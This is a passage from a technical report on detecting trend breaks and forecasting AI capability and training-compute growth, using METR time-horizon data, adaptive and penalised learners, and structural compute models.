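If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, the best-case delay in the compute example rises from 2.5 years to about 3.5. If an analyst ignored this correlation, a test designed to give false alarms in 5% of stable series would give them in about 22% after 12 models.

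The delay can be much longer if shocks never fade, which makes the series a random walk with drift. Suppose six models are released each year, and each adds a random shock to the index, with a standard deviation of 2 points, that all later models inherit. Even an analyst who knew the old growth rate would then need 3.3 years, instead of eight months, to detect a change from 8 to 15.5 points a year. More frequent releases don't shorten this delay if the total random variation per year stays the same, because the extra models only show the same path in finer detail.

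Climate scientists have the same difficulty even with far more data. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the long temperature record for central England, notes that much of the literature assumes independent errors, although errors in climate series are often correlated. It warns that an analyst can mistake a steady trend for a sequence of jumps, or confuse breaks with long memory, in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly.

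Some methods estimate the correlation and the breaks separately. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) works with the differences between successive observations. A level shift affects only one difference, so the analyst can remove that outlier before estimating the correlation. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) models the noise as a random walk plus a short-lived disturbance, and proves that its method finds the right number of jumps as the series grows long. Correlation can make a jump easier to find, because neighbouring observations otherwise differ little. It does not help in this way with a change of slope, which alters each difference only slightly. A series of 17 models is also too short to estimate two kinds of noise as well as a break.

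### Records and model families

A frontier series includes only models that set a record or ranked near the top, so it tends to include models whose measured scores were too high. A constant bias wouldn't affect break detection, but this one grows with the number of competitors. If two equally capable models come out in a quarter, the higher measured score is on average 0.56σ above their true level. With ten such models, the average excess is 1.54σ. For an index with a σ of 2 points, moving from two competitors to ten would raise the record by about 2 points, or three months' growth at the old rate, even if no model were more capable.

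A single overestimate can also produce a false pause. Once a model has set a record that is too high, slightly better models fail to beat it and don't enter the series. The chart then shows a stall, followed by a burst when a much better model arrives.

Gaps in measurement can have a similar effect. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so an analyst using its data would have missed these recent releases.

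Models from one developer often share a base model, training data and methods, so their errors can be correlated. If the errors of m models have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the models count as about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, three models from one developer count as 1.25. Six releases a year, split evenly between two such developers, count as 2.5, which lengthens the best-case delay for the index from eight months to about ten and a half.

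Comparing models from different developers over a short period can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

### A bend or a curve

Telling a break from a smooth curve takes even more data than telling it from a straight line. If the record is equally long before and after a bend, a parabola fitted to the whole record accounts for 15/16 of the squared deviation from a straight line that the bend causes, leaving 1/16 to tell the two apart. In the index example, distinguishing the bend from a straight line takes about 16 months of data on each side, and distinguishing it from a parabola takes 3.3 years. For compute, the figures are 5 and 12.5 years.

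*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four smooth shapes to METR's results for individual tasks. All four predicted left-out data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. With a straight line for ability over time, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, compared with November 2027 for an accelerating curve. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Another of the shapes, which levels off, almost never reached either milestone.

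The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start. Adding METR's older models produced a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well, but the author didn't test a line with a break against the curves.

### When the measuring instrument bends

A break test can treat random measurement error as part of the noise, σ. Error that grows along the series is harder to handle, and the error in time-horizon estimates has been growing since models began to solve METR's hardest tasks.

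Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That interval spans a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, which is nearly 16 months of progress at METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real.

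METR's suite had too few relevant tasks even before it ran out of hard ones. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier models of 2025 fell. If a model succeeds on half of such tasks, a sample of 14 gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Repeating a task adds almost no information if the model always succeeds or always fails at it. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third.

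In its March 2026 note, METR found several errors that mainly affect the newest models:

- None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so little constrains the far end of the success curve. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Its failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.
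- Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four AI research tasks account for most of the difference. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.
- Task lengths are uncertain. When METR has to estimate a length without timing anyone, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are probably overestimates on average, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them.

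METR's rough correction for the uncertain task lengths cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, but barely changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This reduction equals almost three months of growth. If the correction is right, measurement error bends the end of the uncorrected chart upward. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

Replacing the tasks can change the slope too. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised estimated yearly growth from about 10× to 17×, which corresponds to a slope ratio of 1.23. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

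The revision can also affect the apparent bend between older and newer models. METR did not re-estimate any models from before 2023, so for the long trend it joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models. Because the new suite lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon, growth now looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, but a straight line fitted the joined series slightly less well.

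Some measurement errors shift a trend without bending it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 without changing the slope. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, which might change the slope. If it did, the long tasks would look too short and recent growth too slow.

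METR has since added harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks better define the upper end of the success curve. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its previous suite, and even longer tasks are more expensive to time. Lee puts the cost of one human attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more.

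### What shortens the delay

More models per date help if their errors are at least partly independent. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is an example. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that from the public models alone, one could argue that capability had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise grown at its old rate. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump much less plausible. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. But all these models come from one developer. An analyst also has to date them consistently. If public models are dated by release and internal ones by the end of training, the recent part of the series shifts earlier and looks steeper.

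Including models from below the frontier adds more data points, but those models may not accelerate along with the frontier. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

Earlier data make the estimate of the old slope more certain. In the index example, extending the earlier record from one year to two cuts the delay from 23 months to 12. Further extensions help less, because even with an unlimited record the best-case delay is eight months. But old data may describe a different trend. Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards because earlier results were sparse and less representative. When they included them, the slope ratio for 2024 fell from 1.95 to about 1.7.

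Combining independent series can reveal a break that none of them shows clearly alone. Two series that each give an average test statistic of 2 have about 52% power separately. Combined, their statistic averages √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, which gives 80% power. This gain requires both series to have the same break and unrelated errors, but AI measures often test the same models on similar tasks. Ho and colleagues note that the 2024 acceleration they found agrees with a possible speed-up in METR's time horizons, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. The agreement is encouraging, but a model that is unusually good at coding can rise above the trend in both series, so the two tests aren't fully independent.

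An analyst who knows of a cause for a break needs less evidence from the series itself. Suppose the data are five times as likely with a break as without one. An analyst who gave a break a 20% chance beforehand should now give it 56%, while one who had good reason to expect it and started at 50% should give it 83%. If the cause has a definite date, the analyst also doesn't have to search the series for the date of the break.

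The evidence for a cause has to be independent of the bend, however, or the analyst counts the same evidence twice. AI developers announce so many new models and methods that an analyst can find a plausible cause near almost any date. Even a good candidate may not match the timing of the break. Ho and colleagues think the rise of reasoning models probably explains why capabilities began improving faster in 2024, but their best-fitting break comes several months before those models appeared.

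## How adaptive and penalised learners follow a changing trend

A break test may take years to give a clear result, and forecasters have to keep forecasting in the meantime. Adaptive and penalised learners can be used without that result, because they update the trend whenever a new model comes out. Each has a setting that controls how quickly its trend can change. A slower trend follows noise less, but it also keeps the forecasts close to the old trend long after a break.

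Suppose again that a capability index's growth rises from 8 to 15.5 points a year, with no jump in its level. The index is measured once a quarter, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a year has passed since the break. The estimates below are averages over many such series.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window is the simplest adaptive learner. It fits a straight line to the last W years of data and ignores everything older. At time T, it chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimise

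Σ (y_t − a − bt)², summed over observations from T − W to T

The window length W controls how quickly the learner adapts. A one-year window holds five observations, from the date of the break to the present. It gives the correct new slope, 15.5 points a year, but with a standard error of 2.5, because five noisy points don't determine a slope precisely. A two-year window holds nine observations, centred on the break. It gives a slope of 11.75, halfway between the old and new slopes, with a standard error of 1.0.

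Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that using only the data since a break can be a mistake, even if the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. The average squared error of a forecast is its squared bias plus its variance. Starting the window earlier always increases the squared bias, but it also reduces the variance, unless the old data were noisier than the new.

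In the example, the one-year window's forecast of the trend a year ahead has no bias and a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.9 points. Adding one quarter from before the break makes the forecast 1.4 points too low on average but cuts the typical error to 3.5. The two-year window includes too much data from before the break, which gives it a bias of 5.4 points and a typical error of 5.8. If the slope had risen only from 8 to 10, however, the two-year window would have had a smaller typical error than the one-year window, 2.6 points compared with 3.9.

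Pesaran and Timmermann find that data from before a break are generally more useful when the break is small, when the noise increased at the break, or when there are few observations after it. The last condition holds for any recent break in a frontier series.

Forecasters usually know neither the date nor the size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann compared several strategies on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. Estimating the date first helped when the break was large, but for small breaks it was better to ignore the date and average the forecasts from windows of many lengths, which they call pooling. In series with no break, pooling raised the squared error by only two or three percent.

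A formula that explicitly balanced bias against variance generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. The formula needed the break's date and size, and the estimates of both were poor in the simulations. For one small break after observation 25, the estimated date averaged observation 16.

They also suggest a minimum window of two to three observations per unknown parameter. A trend line has two parameters, so the minimum is four to six models.

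### Exponential discounting

A rolling window gives an observation full weight until it drops out. Exponential discounting reduces the weight gradually, by minimising

Σ w^(T − t) × (y_t − a − bt)²

Here T − t is the age of an observation in quarters, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the learner adapts. The memory is about 1/(1 − w) observations. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to track the recent accuracy of two forecasts. Its setting is equivalent to w = 0.8, or a memory of about five observations.

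A slope can adapt much more slowly than the short memory suggests. With a w of 0.8 and a long record before the break, the observations from the break onwards have 67% of the total weight after a year. Yet the estimated slope has risen only from 8 to 10.0, because the older observations lie far from the centre of the data and so have a lot of leverage over the slope. Lowering w to 0.6 raises the estimate to 13.0.

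### A local linear trend and the Kalman filter

A local linear trend treats the level and slope of the series as hidden quantities that can change over time:

y_t = level_t + e_t

level_t = level_(t−1) + slope_(t−1)

slope_t = slope_(t−1) + u_t

The noise e_t affects only one observation, while the shock u_t changes the slope permanently. Some versions add a third random term that lets the level jump too.

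The Kalman filter estimates the level and slope in a loop:

1. Add the slope to the level to predict the next observation.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual observation to get the forecast error.
3. Move the level by one fraction of the error and the slope by a smaller fraction.

These fractions, called gains, depend on how large the noise is relative to the slope shocks. In the textbook approach, the analyst simply imposes this ratio, according to *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (Goulet Coulombe, 2020). If the variance of the noise is 18 times that of the slope shocks, the gains settle at 1/2 for the level and 1/6 for the slope after the first few observations. If the level is 100 and the slope is 2 points a quarter, the filter predicts 102. If the next model scores 105, the error is 3, so the level becomes 103.5 and the slope 2.5 points a quarter. One model has raised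 the estimated growth rate from 8 to 10 points a year.

The ratio can also be read as a belief about how stable the trend is. With noise of 2 points, a ratio of 18 implies that the growth rate, measured in points per year, typically changes by about 3.8 over a year. A forecaster who expects changes half that size should use a ratio of 72. In the example, the filter with a ratio of 18 estimates a slope of 13.8 points per year after the break.

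### Ridge and lasso penalties

Penalised learners charge for each change in the trend by minimising

squared error + λ × total size of the changes

A higher value of the tuning parameter λ means slower adaptation. Ridge regression measures the size of the changes by the sum of their squares, and the lasso by the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose the slope rises by 7.5 points in total. The ridge penalty is 56.25λ for a single jump but only 11.25λ for five equal steps of 1.5, so ridge tends to produce many small changes. The lasso penalty is 7.5λ in both cases, so spreading the change out does not reduce it. The lasso removes any change that improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, which usually leaves a few abrupt changes. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021) explain in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* that ridge shrinks coefficients towards zero without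 ever reaching it, while the lasso can set them to exactly zero.

In Bayesian terms, the ridge penalty corresponds to a normal prior on each coefficient and the lasso penalty to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails. The theory that Masini and colleagues survey assumes a series whose average and variance stay constant, so its guarantees don't automatically apply to a rising trend.

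The fused lasso penalises the absolute difference between neighbouring coefficients. If the coefficients are the levels of a series, the fit is a set of flat steps, which suits level shifts. *A Priori Denoising Strategies for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) calls this the simplest member of the ℓ1 trend filtering family. The next member penalises changes in slope and is more useful for AI trends.

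### Trend filtering

ℓ1 trend filtering chooses a fitted value x_t for each date to minimise

Σ (y_t − x_t)² + λ Σ |x_(t−1) − 2x_t + x_(t+1)|

The expression between the bars is the change in slope at time t, which is zero when three neighbouring fitted values lie on a straight line. "ℓ1" means a sum of absolute values. The penalty sets most slope changes to exactly zero, so the fitted trend is a series of straight segments joined at kinks.

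In *ℓ1 Trend Filtering*, Kim, Koh and colleagues (2009) proposed the method as a variation on the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics that penalises squared rather than absolute changes in slope. Squaring produces a smooth curve, and Lee, Liao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sparse HP Filter* that it can't produce kinks, for the same reason that ridge regression can't set coefficients to zero. The Hodrick–Prescott filter is closely related to the Kalman filter. With λ set to 18, its trend ends at the same level and slope as the local linear trend with a variance ratio of 18.

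As the penalty λ approaches zero, the trend passes through every observation, and a forecast extends the line through the last two. In the example, the slope of that line has a standard error of 11.3 points a year, which is larger than the old slope. With a very large λ, the trend is a single straight line fitted to the whole record. Fitted to four years of quarterly data, that line would still have a slope of only 9.3 points a year after the break. Kim and colleagues show that the ℓ1 trend becomes exactly straight once λ passes a finite value, whereas the Hodrick–Prescott trend only approaches a straight line.

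They also prove that if a new observation falls within a certain interval, the ℓ1 trend extends its last segment and nothing else changes. This is useful for forecasting from noisy records, because a model that scores slightly above trend doesn't change the forecast, whereas it would change the slope in a Kalman filter.

An analyst can get more or fewer kinks by changing λ, which *Joint Linear Trend Recovery Using L1 Regularization* (2021) describes as the parameter that controls the number of linear pieces. Although the kinks look like dated breaks, they aren't the result of a significance test. Kim and colleagues simulated a series of 1,000 observations with eight changes of slope. Their method found four kinks at λ = 35,000 and seven at λ = 5,000.

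Lee and colleagues were concerned that the ℓ1 penalty produces too many kinks. They added a cap on the number of kinks to the Hodrick–Prescott filter and applied it to COVID-19 contact rates in five countries. The capped filter produced fewer kinks than ℓ1 trend filtering and fit the data equally well, and the dates of the kinks matched actual events well. But the cap is a second setting the analyst has to choose.

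### Time-varying coefficients as ridge regression

The same approach works when the forecast depends on something other than time. An analyst might want to let the effect of training compute on capability drift, for example. The usual model is

y_t = X_t β_t + e_t, with β_t = β_(t−1) + u_t

where X_t contains the explanatory variables and β_t their coefficients at time t. Goulet Coulombe showed that estimating this model amounts to minimising

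Σ (y_t − X_t β_t)² + λ Σ ‖β_t − β_(t−1)‖²

Each coefficient equals its starting value plus all the shocks so far, β_t = β_0 + u_1 + … + u_t. Substituting this into the formula turns the problem into an ordinary ridge regression with the shocks as the unknowns. If all coefficients drift equally fast, λ is the noise variance divided by the product of the shock variance and the number of coefficients. With one coefficient, this is the ratio that sets the gains in a Kalman filter.

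The model has a separate set of coefficients for every date, so it can fit any data perfectly unless the penalty restrains it. As with a second trend line, a better fit alone is no evidence of a change. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this on data where the true coefficient path is known. With almost no penalty, the model explained 99.5% of the variance, mostly by fitting noise. With constant coefficients, it explained 66.9%. With the λ that tracked the true path, it explained 69.6%, hardly more than with constant coefficients. The book treats choosing λ, a noise ratio or a window width as the same decision.

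### Why the better forecaster can be the worse detector

An analyst could try to detect a break by watching an adaptive learner's slope. The table compares several learners one year after the break. The fourth column shows how many standard errors the estimated slope is from the old slope of 8, which is treated as known. The last column shows the typical error when forecasting the trend a year ahead. The last two rows assume a long stable record before the break.

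| Learner | Estimated slope | Standard error | Distance from old slope | Typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year window | 15.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 15-month window | 14.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Two-year window | 11.75 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Kalman filter, ratio of 18 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Discounting, w = 0.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 8.1 |

The one-year window gives unbiased forecasts with a smaller typical error than the two-year window, but the two-year window gives stronger evidence of a break (3.6 standard errors, compared with 3.0). Discounting with a w of 0.8 gives the worst forecasts in the table and the strongest evidence of a break.

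This happens because a forecast needs an accurate estimate of the new slope, while detection only requires showing that the slope is no longer 8. An estimate of 10 is good evidence of that if it is precise enough. Using old data pulls the estimate back towards 8, but it reduces the noise even more.

A learner that doesn't adapt at all can be even better for detecting a break. In the best case for a break test, where the old line and the break date are known, the evidence would average 5.1 standard errors. But the old line would forecast badly, predicting 15 points too low a year ahead.

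### Adapting to a break is not reporting it

After a break, an adaptive learner that works well makes larger forecast errors for a while, then corrects its slope, and its errors return to normal. The table shows the average amount by which new observations exceed the Kalman filter's one-quarter-ahead forecasts and the old trend line.

| Quarters since the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
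| Kalman filter, ratio of 18 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Old trend line, left unchanged | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 15.0 |

In a stable series, the filter's errors have a standard deviation of about 2.6. The average error after the break never gets that large, even though growth has nearly doubled. If the analyst treats any error above two standard deviations as a warning, even the worst quarter has only about a 15% chance of triggering one. After two years the errors look normal again, so an analyst who saw only the errors would miss the break.

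The gap from the old line keeps growing, and after a year it is nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise. To report a break, the analyst therefore needs a reference forecast that is fixed, or at least much slower to adapt, and a threshold for how large the gap must be, neither of which an adaptive forecast supplies. The threshold depends on how many false alarms are acceptable.

*Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2020) describes a system that separates forecasting from change detection. It forecasts asylum applications in Europe up to four weeks ahead with models refitted on moving windows. An early-warning step looks for change points in the data on events, internet searches and border crossings. This step also divides each series' six-week average by its 24-week average and issues an alert when the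 ratio passes a threshold.

The 24-week average is the reference. Carammia and colleagues chose moving thresholds because countries have very different normal levels, and fixed thresholds could produce inconsistent false alarms. But the reference adapts too, so a slow enough change would raise both averages together and never trigger an alert.

An AI forecaster could do the same by publishing an adaptive forecast as the best current estimate of growth and keeping the old trend line to measure how far the record has moved from it.

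### Why tuning fails on short series

The speed setting matters more than the choice of learner, and forecasters usually pick it by cross-validation. For a trend, they go back to earlier dates, forecast the next observation with each candidate setting, and keep the setting with the smallest errors. *Fast and Flexible ADMM Algorithms for Trend Filtering* (2014) calls choosing λ a long-standing statistical issue for all such methods. The problem is worse in a short series, because cross-validation can only use breaks that have already happened to determine how fast to adapt.

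Slow learners forecast better when the record has no break. While the index grows at a steady 8 points a year, the typical error one quarter ahead, including the noise in the new observation, is 2.5 points for the two-year window and 2.9 for the one-year window. Cross-validation will tend to choose the longer window, so the forecaster will be using the slower learner when the break comes.

The forecaster also can't quickly correct the setting afterwards. A year after the break, the two-year window's squared error is larger than the shorter window's by 4.5 on average, but the difference varies from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of about 15, so the forecaster can't tell from a few quarters which window is better. By the time more forecasts have accumulated, both windows contain only data from after the break, and the longer one is better again.

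Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last quarter of each series for this kind of comparison. With 17 models, the last quarter provides about four forecasts. They warn that a short evaluation period makes the ranking of methods too noisy, while a long one favours methods that did well earlier in the sample.

Lee and colleagues instead left out one day at a time and predicted it from the rest of the record. This mostly tests how well a method fills gaps, whereas a forecaster has to predict beyond the end of the series. The cross-validation behind the eight-month halving time for algorithmic progress has the same limitation.

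*Ensemble Modeling for Time Series Forecasting* (Boussioux, Mao and Bertsimas, 2023) shows how a well-tuned adaptive method, Adaptive Ridge, can fail. Adaptive Ridge combines several forecasts and adjusts their weights according to each one's recent errors. It learns the rule for adjusting the weights from past data, and the rule then stays fixed. In simulations, it had a lower average error than rolling ridge, which refits on recent data, in seven of eight scenarios. It did not in the eighth, where a sudden shift first appeared after tuning, because the training data contained nothing similar.

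Adaptive Ridge was unstable with 200 or fewer past observations and needed about 1,000 to match the best simpler methods. For short records, Boussioux and colleagues recommend rolling ridge or recursive least squares, which updates a regression after each observation.

Even a well-chosen penalty works badly near the end of a record. Suppose there are 17 quarterly observations and the analyst already knows where the slope changed, so that only the size of the change is uncertain. If c is the unpenalised estimate of the change, then

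ridge estimate = c × S / (S + λ)

lasso estimate = c − λ / (2S), or zero if that is negative (for a positive c)

S measures how much information the data contain about the bend, specifically the part that a single straight line can't fit. S is small for a recent bend because few observations follow it and they are still close to the old line. The table shows the estimates for a true change of 7.5 points a year, ignoring noise. The formulas use slopes in points per quarter, but the table gives results in points per year.

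| Age of the bend | S | Ridge, λ = 18 | Lasso, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 25.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| One year | 12.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

Under the lasso, the same penalty that shrinks a two-year-old bend by about a third removes a six-month-old bend completely. This λ is already fairly lenient, since noise in a stable series would still produce a false bend at the midpoint about one time in seven. Lowering λ enough to keep the recent bend would produce many more false ones.

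AI trends have far too few data points for methods designed for long records. Dai and colleagues tested a ridge adapter as a baseline for their own method. The adapter corrects the forecasts of a large pretrained time-series model, and is first fitted after 512 training windows have accumulated. Each window contains 520 past observations, about 30 times as many as the 17 models in TasteVal's trend.

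Even with that much data, the adapter wasn't reliable. It reduced the average squared error by 2% to 6% on four electricity-transformer datasets, but more than doubled it on exchange rates and roughly quadrupled it on weather. Dai and colleagues used a fixed penalty for the adapter throughout.

Instead of relying on cross-validation, a forecaster with fewer than 20 models can pool windows of different lengths, or choose the setting from an explicit belief about how much growth rates change. The second option makes the assumption easy to challenge. A year after the break in the example, a Kalman filter with a ratio of 18 estimates growth of 13.8 points a year, and one with a ratio of 72 estimates 12.1. Publishing both estimates would show readers how much the forecast depends on the setting.

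## What fixed structural models foresee and what they miss

Adaptive and penalised learners respond to a trend change only after it appears in the data. A fixed structural model can forecast a change earlier because some of the causes it models have foreseeable limits.

### The compute identity

The simplest structural model of training compute is true by definition:

training compute = chips used × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

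Speed is the chip's peak rate in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay from 2025, assumes that the largest models of 2024 were trained on about 100,000 H100 chips for 3.5 months at 40% utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 3.5 months is 9.2 million seconds, so the total is 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

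A limit on any one factor implies a future slope change. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. If compute grows 5× a year, the other three factors together must grow about 3.6× a year (5 / 1.4). Once duration stops growing, compute growth will fall to that rate unless another factor speeds up.

A break test would take years to detect this change. With five models a year and the noise assumed in the earlier compute example, even an analyst who knew the old trend and the date of the change would need 3.3 years of data from after the change. By then, extrapolating the old trend would overestimate compute by a factor of three.

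A limit on spending would have a larger effect. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the cost of the largest training system was growing about 2.35× a year, while compute per dollar grew about 1.4×. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay describes as unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off, compute growth falls from 3.55× a year to 1.4×. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

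The forecast, however, comes from assumptions about each factor rather than from the identity itself, and those assumptions depend partly on how the analyst divides up the total. A commenter on the essay instead multiplied chip efficiency, chip production and the share of chips used in one training run. This gave almost the same growth at first but 1.56× per year after the slowdown, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17.

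### How long a training run should last

Longer runs use more compute, but they also commit the developer to older chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the two effects balance. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and has to finish by date T. Compute per dollar improves at a continuous rate g, so a run that starts at date S achieves

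total compute ∝ e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting slightly later increases the first term at rate g and shrinks the second at rate 1/(T − S). The total is largest when the two rates are equal, so the best duration is 1/g. If only hardware improves, at g = 0.281, the best duration is 3.6 years. If algorithms also improve, it is shorter, because a developer largely fixes the training method at the start.

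Epoch AI's later estimate uses algorithmic progress of 3× a year and hardware progress of 1.35× a year. That gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so runs longer than 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2), are no longer worthwhile. On the 1.4× trend, frontier runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, but the estimates earlier in this report range from 1.9× to 10×. The table varies only this rate in Epoch's calculation.

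| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest worthwhile run | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 12.7 months | Mid-2028 |
| 3× | 8.6 months | May 2027 |
| 4× | 7.1 months | Late 2026 |
| 6× | 5.7 months | Early 2026 |
| 10× | 4.6 months | Mid-2025 |

If either of the two highest rates is right, runs should already have stopped getting longer. Public data for 2026 can't show whether they have, because developers of closed models rarely disclose how long they trained. Epoch's trend implies that a frontier run now lasts a little over seven months, but gw noted that outsiders usually expect three or four. If that lower estimate is right, runs may have stopped getting longer well before the 8.6-month limit, though the estimate may cover only pretraining.

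Even if the duration of training runs reaches a limit, growth in total compute may not slow. Epoch notes that developers could respond by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several of them.

### Longer waits for larger clusters

A second Epoch analysis, from 2025, concerns the number of chips a developer can obtain. Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each scale of investment, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model:

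| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

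Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. It assumed that investors would scale up in steps, waiting to see returns from each step before paying for the next. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year in dollar terms. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5× a year.

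The five-year delay is hard to reproduce. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each gives a delay of less than two years. Epoch says that the delays accumulate but doesn't give a formula. In its caveats, it puts the increase in lead time at eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is also plausible.

So far, spending has grown faster than even the version of the forecast without delays. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Construction has been fairly quick too. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, at or below the bottom of the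 range in the table. But Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction begins, so these times leave out earlier planning and financing.

This is consistent with the lead-time model, because the clusters of 2026 come from decisions made one to three years earlier. The slowdown would appear later, and OpenAI's plans already hint at it. The company expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would be 2.5× a year, down from about 3×.

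Epoch AI's list of planned sites gives a more specific forecast. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. It expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, when new sites would bring the record back towards its trend. Colossus 2 was still the largest in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who saw only past records could easily mistake a pause of more than a year for a lasting slowdown, but the construction plans give good reason to expect the pause to be temporary.

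### From compute to time horizons

A compute forecast becomes a capability forecast only with a model that connects the two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built one for METR's time horizon. It starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation has the same form as Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model, with experimental compute in place of research labour.

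The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is therefore proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

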